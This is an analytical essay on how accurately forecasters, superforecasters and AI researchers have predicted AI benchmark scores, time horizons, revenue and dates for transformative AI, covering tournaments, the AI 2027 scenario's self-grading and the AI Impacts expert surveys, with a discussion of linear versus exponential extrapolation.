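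Even with good data, forecasters have to decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. Forecasters can pool the experience of all countries and designs, or assume that manufacturers learn only from their own region or type of machine. Even with the same learning rate, these choices produce substantially different cost forecasts. An invention that nobody has built has no record to extend, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

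## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

People often start forecasting scores on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, when it is only a few months old, so they have almost no past trend to extend. Forecasting tournaments measure how accurate such forecasts are. The organisers set the question, date and scoring rule in advance, ask for probabilities as well as best guesses, and reward accuracy. Many entrants are superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments.

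### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

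In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected the best system to score 12.7 percent on MATH, but it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU they had expected 57.1 percent, but the result was about 68 percent. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Recognition of actions in videos also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but recognition of images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

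The forecasters expected progress on MATH to accelerate. The best score was 6.9 percent when they started, and they expected 12.7 percent in 2022 and over 50 percent in 2025. A straight line through the first two numbers reaches only about 33 percent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at the time that they expected so much, but models reached the score forecast for 2025 three years early.

The jump came from one system, Minerva, which Google published on the date the forecast was for. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low.

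Extending a trend would not have helped much, because Steinhardt and his colleagues, who built MATH, had found that larger models did only slightly better on it. Minerva improved its score through further training on mathematical text and by writing out its working. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the paper that introduced it.

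Hypermind's software may have made the forecasts look worse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that with a wider limit the MMLU result might have fallen within his range, but that 50.3 percent on MATH would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast without this limit. The group saw only about a one-in-four chance that scores on MATH would pass 50.3 percent by 2026.

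### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. As he reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), the best MATH score that counted was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

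His written reasons also hold up fairly well. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each could add. Most of them contributed. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new system might use less specialised mathematical training than Minerva did.

Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. When Steinhardt made his forecast, their median for 2023 was 72.5 percent, even though he estimated that combining two existing systems would already have given 74.2 percent. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 86.4 percent. One participant thought that poorly informed forecasters had guessed lower because Hypermind plotted the current score. Another reader wondered whether some of the forecasts were out of date.

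In 2022, Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. A year later, the experts who entered formal forecasts looked better than the generalists. He suggests that the sceptical experts he had in mind in 2022 were talking casually in hallways, whereas the later group had to write down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the contest as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023. That describes the first year well but omits that by the second year some forecasters were close on both benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about one.

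By the end of 2024 the best systems scored above 90 percent on both MATH and MMLU, which leaves little room for further surprises on either test. Percentage scores are also an awkward test of Kurzweil's claim, because a score of 50.3 percent cannot double and benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. The forecasters mainly struggled to guess when the steep part of the curve would start.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

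A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, allows a comparison between AI and other technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran it from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

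The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. For the questions about AI, the table shows the average probability that each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
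| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Apart from the Olympiad, the experts' individual misses were mild, since an outcome with a one-in-four probability is not very surprising. All four results went the same way, but progress in language models drove them all, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be. The samples of AI specialists were also small. The Forecasting Research Institute lists only five domain experts for one of the tournament's questions about general AI.

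Some of the superforecasters' first-stage forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Steinhardt notes that when Minerva was about to score 50 percent on MATH, or had just done so, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. He attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and says some may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited Steinhardt's first results, a score of 50.3 percent against an expected 12.7 percent, as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

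The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes a year and the median expert 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. The International Energy Agency had put it at almost 10,000 tonnes in 2022, so a forecaster who expected no growth would have been right.

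The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from greater enthusiasm for their own subject rather than from a better understanding of its pace.

### Caution and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate and perhaps beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

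The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The good result for trend extrapolation therefore doesn't mean that it predicted the AI scores. The explanation also suggests one reason for the superforecasters' low numbers. A person who gives dramatic events a low probability will score well on most questions about nuclear weapons or bioweapons, but will score worse when the dramatic event is an Olympiad gold medal. This error doesn't come from assuming linear growth, because a medal is a single event with no growth rate to misjudge.

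Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts and superforecasters didn't change each other's views much, despite four months of debate and a reward for good arguments. People's short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risks, so we can't use the scores so far to decide which group to believe about 2100.

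### Expecting the trend to slow

The tournament's questions about money and efficiency come closer to testing how people think about growth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts the answers into yearly growth rates and compares them with the rates used by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

| Yearly growth | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
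| Spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 62–347% | 23–58% | 41–70% |

At 11 percent a year, spending doubles in about six and a half years, and at 34 percent, the bottom of Epoch's range, it doubles in less than two and a half. Someone else calculated these growth rates from forecasts for a few dates, so the rates can't prove that the forecasters themselves thought in percentages.

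Teams that expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost under $40 million wrote that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that recent growth could not continue for long, and that companies were cutting costs. They had considered the exponential trend and expected it to end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, although his figure may have covered more than the final training run.

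The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the panellists' written reasons for their forecasts. They found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, which a median forecast doesn't show, and half from each person's own uncertainty.

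In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

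A reader of that post points out that the test had only 15 problems. The leading earlier models had each solved one, or 7 percent, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any AI system. The forecast was still too low, since the median expert had expected about two solved problems by the end of 2026 and five by 2030.

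Going from 7 to 14 percent in a year and then adding the same number of points each year would give about 43 percent by the end of 2030. The median expert forecast was ten points lower, and this linear extrapolation would have been more accurate.

### Three hours and six minutes

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to analyse because it has no ceiling at 100 percent. The question used the 80 percent horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public 3.

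The experts' median forecast implied a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. That matches METR's original exponential trend almost exactly, though the horizon had grown faster since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record would then have to rise only another 10 percent to reach the experts' median by the end of the year. If it doubled every seven months from Mythos's level, it would reach about 6.7 hours by then. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said its figures for that month were not robust.

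The experts do not seem to have expected the seven-month trend to last. They gave an even chance that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.23 doublings, which the old trend would complete by September 2027. Even if the horizon grew linearly, at the rate implied by their own figures for April and December 2026, it would reach eight hours in about September 2028. The forecasts of the record and of the date can be compared directly because the record can only rise, so a consistent forecaster's median date for eight hours is the date when their median record reaches eight hours. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is close to the linear projection, but the experts must have expected a much sharper slowdown.

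Superforecasters sometimes extend an exponential deliberately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of them forecasts self-driving cars' share of the ride-hailing market. He starts at 2.2 percent in 2027 and roughly doubles the share each year, reaching 17.3 percent in 2030. He says a single flat year, perhaps after an accident and a change in the rules, would change the forecast dramatically. At his growth rate, it would halve the 2030 figure.

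### AI 2027 and a scenario that ran fast

Other forecasters overestimated progress. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within a year. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

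In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario. It compared the pace of change in each measured quantity with the scenario's and concluded that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the progress predicted for the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating, and got between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Kurzweil's scores showed that forecasters who grade themselves deserve some suspicion, but here the authors chose the method that gave them a lower score.

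Their largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Much of that error was in their estimate of the starting point. After their forecast came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh, because the change during 2025 was considerable even if the level was lower than they had thought.

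The grade on time horizons depends on which of the authors' curves one uses. Actual growth was slightly faster than a central version of their April 2025 model, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve they had published, which contained a mistake. The central version predicts an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's three hours would take more than five doublings in under eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected 3.4 hours on the same date. Both forecasts assume compound growth, at least up to that date, but the first is 35 times higher because it assumes that growth will speed up enormously.

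### Benchmarks and revenue

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast both benchmark results and AI's practical effects for the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the public did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored their forecasts.

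| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
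| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting values make the benchmark forecasts look a little more impressive than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the top score on FrontierMath to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent, and some people made their forecasts already knowing those results. Even so, two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high.

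Forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were training hard for it and that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and was puzzled that scores had stopped short of 90 percent. It doubted that faulty problems were the reason. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, which found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If the audit is right, a system that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the tests in training, would have scored about 84 percent, a ceiling the forecasters did not know about when they predicted 88.

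Respondents missed on Cybench for different reasons. Some said the test was hard but didn't extend its trend, and others thought companies would avoid publicising a system that was good at hacking. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did. Many misjudged the threshold, arguing that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat. The rating could also rise if AI gave useful help to people with basic training, and OpenAI's systems met that condition.

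Revenue came to almost twice the median forecast. Many forecasters assumed in their written reasons that revenue would double or triple in a year, which is compound growth and very fast by ordinary standards. The survey's starting figure was out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. But even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue had grown almost fivefold. AI 2027 did better, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI alone against an actual figure of about $20 billion. One of the scenario's graders says in a comment at Second Thoughts that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

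This makes it hard to say that benchmark scores simply improve faster than usefulness. If revenue measures usefulness, even enthusiasts underestimated how useful AI would be. But revenue also depends on customers' hopes and how hard companies sell, and programmers in the METR trial willingly used AI tools without getting faster. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on these forecasts as people who expected it later.

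### Ten predictions for 2026

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about specific tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one to which she gave a 20 percent chance. She scored the predictions in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and AI systems did much of the checking.

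AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple commercial-quality story game. Cotra counted one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, as achieved in spirit, because AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. However, people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal.

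She concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she predicted, but her probabilities suggest a smaller gap. They add up to five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if successes come at an even pace. The actual count by then was three or four. Ten tasks are too few to show which estimate of the gap is right. Some of her colleagues had told her in January that the predictions were too optimistic.

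Progress varied much more between areas than the total suggests. AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecast in mathematics but roughly matched it in organising events, where little had happened. Nobody had documented an AI system planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for a hundred guests was far out of reach. Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

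## Expert surveys and long-range dates for transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers have been asking experts when it will arrive since at least 2009, though nobody can yet score the forecasts. The answers can still show whether the experts were thinking linearly, because linear thinking leads to recognisable kinds of dates and patterns of revision.

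### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of 12 hours, up from 4 hours six months ago, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. A linear forecaster adds 8 hours every six months, or 16 a year, and gets

(2,000 − 12) / 16 ≈ 124 years

An exponential forecaster would count the doublings needed to go from 12 hours to 2,000, which is log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4. The table shows how long that would take if each doubling takes seven months (METR's original estimate) or four months (about what the rise from 4 to 12 hours implies).

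| Target | Linear | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 124 years | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6,000 hours | 374 years | 5.2 years | 3.0 years |

Tripling the target adds 250 years to the linear forecast but only about six months to the fastest exponential one.

The linear forecaster would also have to move the predicted date more than a century earlier within a year. If the horizon really doubled every four months, it would reach 96 hours after a year, having gained 62 of those hours in the last six months. The same linear method would then give 15 years instead of 124.

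All these figures assume that the trend continues. The horizon would never reach 2,000 hours if it levelled off at 1,000, and it would take 3.4 years to get there if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent longer than the one before.

AI that can complete long software tasks may also fall well short of transforming society. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. METR's trend points only to the early end of that range. He includes later dates to allow for obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028, and for the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

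Alexander then adds a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of these jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 50 percent chance that the gap will last less than ten years, and notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread through most jobs. Ten years is four times as long as the climb from 12 to 2,000 hours at the faster rate. An error about adoption could therefore matter more than an error about the growth of AI's abilities.

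### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known survey dates come from AI Impacts, which has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey, which 352 of 1,634 invited researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had response rates of 17 and 15 percent. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but researchers from the added ones gave similar answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024, sending 19,874 invitations, and published the results in September 2026.

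Some respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which the surveys define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a similar question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone adopts them.

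| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the first three surveys, each person gave three points, such as the years with a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50 percent. People often call this date a median forecast, but it is not the median respondent's answer.

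The form of the question strongly affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the even-odds date for all tasks was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, people who gave dates also expected faster growth than people who gave amounts. The dates were more accurate in that experiment, but nobody knows the right answer for AI.

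The sample probably overrepresents sceptics. People working in industry were only 61 percent as common among those who replied in 2023 as among those who didn't, judging by a random sample of both groups. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. A sample with more company researchers would probably have given earlier dates, but those dates might not have been more accurate, because people who expect fast progress have more reason to join such a company.

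### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks. Under the survey's definitions, it should be no later, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do that job. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

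Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question started by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last for machines to master. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, the broad category that includes their own work.

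I suspect that naming the last job has a large effect, because it makes people imagine the hardest case just before they give a date for all jobs. The hardest cases also made a large difference in an earlier survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast for an even chance was 25 years for 90 percent of tasks and 50 years for 99 percent.

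Expecting linear progress can't by itself produce the gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations, because it would delay both. It could widen an existing gap, since a forecaster who assumes linear progress turns a threefold difference in targets into hundreds of years. But respondents must first think that doing all occupations is harder than doing all tasks, and that idea has to come from the wording of the questions.

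The AI Impacts question requires machines to beat human workers at every task, and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead compares full automation with a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That would be a much easier target, and a later date for full automation would then make sense, so the comparison makes the gap look less strange than it is.

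In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats the two questions as versions of the same question and pools the 2023 answers with equal weight. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He also uses the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, though he has little confidence that the median is better.

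The pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between inconsistent answers, and few respondents may believe it. Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to one year. The middle half of his pooled respondents gave chances from 1 to 60 percent for full automation by 2048. On the occupations question alone, many put the chance by 2100 near zero and many others put it near certainty.

His strongest reason for pooling is that other writers choose one date for their readers. Among the first twenty articles he found that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. A reader of this literature would think AI researchers expected full automation around 2047, without learning that they also gave 2116 as the date for occupations.

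### A straight line gave an earlier date

The 2023 survey also allows a more direct test of linear thinking. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each answer in a straight line. For example, if an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 20 years.

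A linear extrapolation of the experts' own experience gave a median of 19 years. Asked directly for dates, the experts put the even-odds date 24 years away for all tasks and 93 years away for all occupations. They therefore expected progress to take longer than the extrapolation implied, even though 60 percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17 percent said it had been slower.

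The comparison is rough because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is easier than reaching it in all of them, so a later date for all tasks is reasonable. The calculation as printed also seems to count from when each person started working in the area. If Grace and colleagues did not subtract the years already worked, typically about five, the remaining wait would be shorter than 19 years.

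Responses to the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues follow a similar pattern. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5 percent of paid tasks and would be able to do 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. At the pace of the first five years, machines would reach 99 percent in about 21 years, but the median forecast was 50 years. These experts expected the last tasks to be much harder to automate, and they may be right.

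"Linear expectation" can therefore mean very different forecasts, depending on the scale. A straight line on a scale of hours put a working year of AI labour 124 years away, while a straight line on a scale that ends at human level gave 19 years, less than the experts' own forecasts. One would have to know which scale experts have in mind before saying that they are too cautious because they think linearly.

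### Panels, modellers and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates in April and May 2026, despite the progress since the last AI Impacts survey. The institute asked whether more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance and, assuming it happens, named 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance but named 2047.

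The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of each occupation's valuable non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

Without the condition, the experts' date is later. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), which their answers place in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions.

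The panel's date is later than the 2042 estimate in the last AI Impacts survey, and its definition of AGI doesn't easily explain the difference. The definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, which should make AGI easier to reach. But it also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel accept that it qualifies, which could push the date later. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers do.

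The experts' 2050 date for AGI doesn't look like a linear forecast on METR's scale either. They expect the 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. If we use a 2,000-hour horizon as a crude stand-in for AGI, a straight line through those forecasts would take more than a thousand years to reach it. Getting there between 2030 and 2050 would take eight doublings of two and a half years each. The experts' answers therefore fit continued exponential growth at about a quarter of METR's original rate.

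The group behind *AI 2027* gives much earlier dates. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) quotes the group's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, which says that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, or between 2027 and 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts do not reach even a 25 percent chance until after 2036.

Forecasters on Metaculus are also closer to this group than to the panel. According to Grace and colleagues, their median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, so if this is the same question, the date had moved later during a year of rapid progress. The question also requires that the system can direct a robot to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even while AI improves at programming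 and mathematics.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 percent of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The poll counted as AGI any system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a lower standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's. It was a small online poll, so the percentages are not precise. But disagreement about whether AGI exists today can't be about future growth, so much of the spread in dates must come from what people mean by AGI.

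### Revisions in one direction

The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved earlier in each new AI Impacts survey, from 2061 to 2060, then 2047, then 2042. This may be because experts underestimate progress and keep having to correct themselves.

The argument has a sound basis in probability theory. Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives an event today, and pₜ₊₁ the probability they will give it next year. A forecaster who uses all the available information should satisfy

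E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ

where E means the average over everything that they might learn in between. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2040 but expects next year's news to raise this to either 40 or 50 percent, with equal probability. They should then already say 45 percent. If outsiders can predict the direction of the next revision, the current forecast is ignoring something.

The rule applies to probabilities, but median dates can behave differently. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving each year, with an expected wait of twenty years. As with the 20-sided die, the expected wait is still twenty years after each year without it, so the forecast date moves one year later. Most revisions will be small postponements, even though the forecaster is making no mistake. Repeated postponements are therefore weaker evidence of bias than repeated moves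 to earlier dates, like those in the AI Impacts surveys.

But there have been only three moves. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go earlier one time in eight. The first shifted the date by only one year over six years, which could easily be noise. Both large moves came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus's date also moved much earlier between 2023 and 2025, but its forecasters were reacting to the same systems, so this adds little independent evidence. One unexpected advance in language models could have changed everyone's forecast.

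Other comparisons weaken the pattern further. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than the 2061 of the first AI Impacts survey, although Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts date for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier.

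Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 specific tasks and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. Part of this shift may be an artefact, because their curves start at the survey date, so even a task that AI can already do gets a future date.

The surveys also allow a small test of whether anyone could have predicted the next revision. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys were each about fourteen months apart. For the 2024 survey, someone who expected another 13-year move would have predicted 2034, while someone who expected no change would have predicted 2047. The result was 2042, which was closer to the forecast of no change. Someone who predicted only that the date would move somewhat earlier would have been right.

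That could mean that experts accept new evidence only gradually, which would make their dates too late for years after a surprise. It could also mean that they were responding to new progress in 2024, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months before the last survey. Two moves are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The size of the revisions doesn't fit linear forecasting well. When a quantity is growing exponentially and is still far from its target, a linear forecaster's predicted wait roughly halves with each doubling. The predicted wait for all tasks fell from 38 years in 2022 to 18 at the end of 2024, which would correspond to a doubling about every 2.2 years. At that rate, the wait would have fallen from 45 years in 2016 to about seven by 2022. It actually fell to 38, almost exactly the drop expected from six years passing. A linear forecaster could have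 produced this pattern only if growth sped up sharply around 2022, which would have surprised an exponential forecaster too.

Averages can also hide how differently people revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 15 percent raised their estimate by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one, after following the same nine months of news.

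Even if forecast dates for AI kept moving earlier for a long time, that would be evidence about only one technology. If people generally underestimated progress, the dates for other difficult technologies should also keep moving earlier, but those for fusion power have repeatedly moved later.

### How experts judge acceleration

If AI speeds up AI research, even a correctly extended exponential will give too late a date. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents judged an argument that this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years once machines do nearly all research. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

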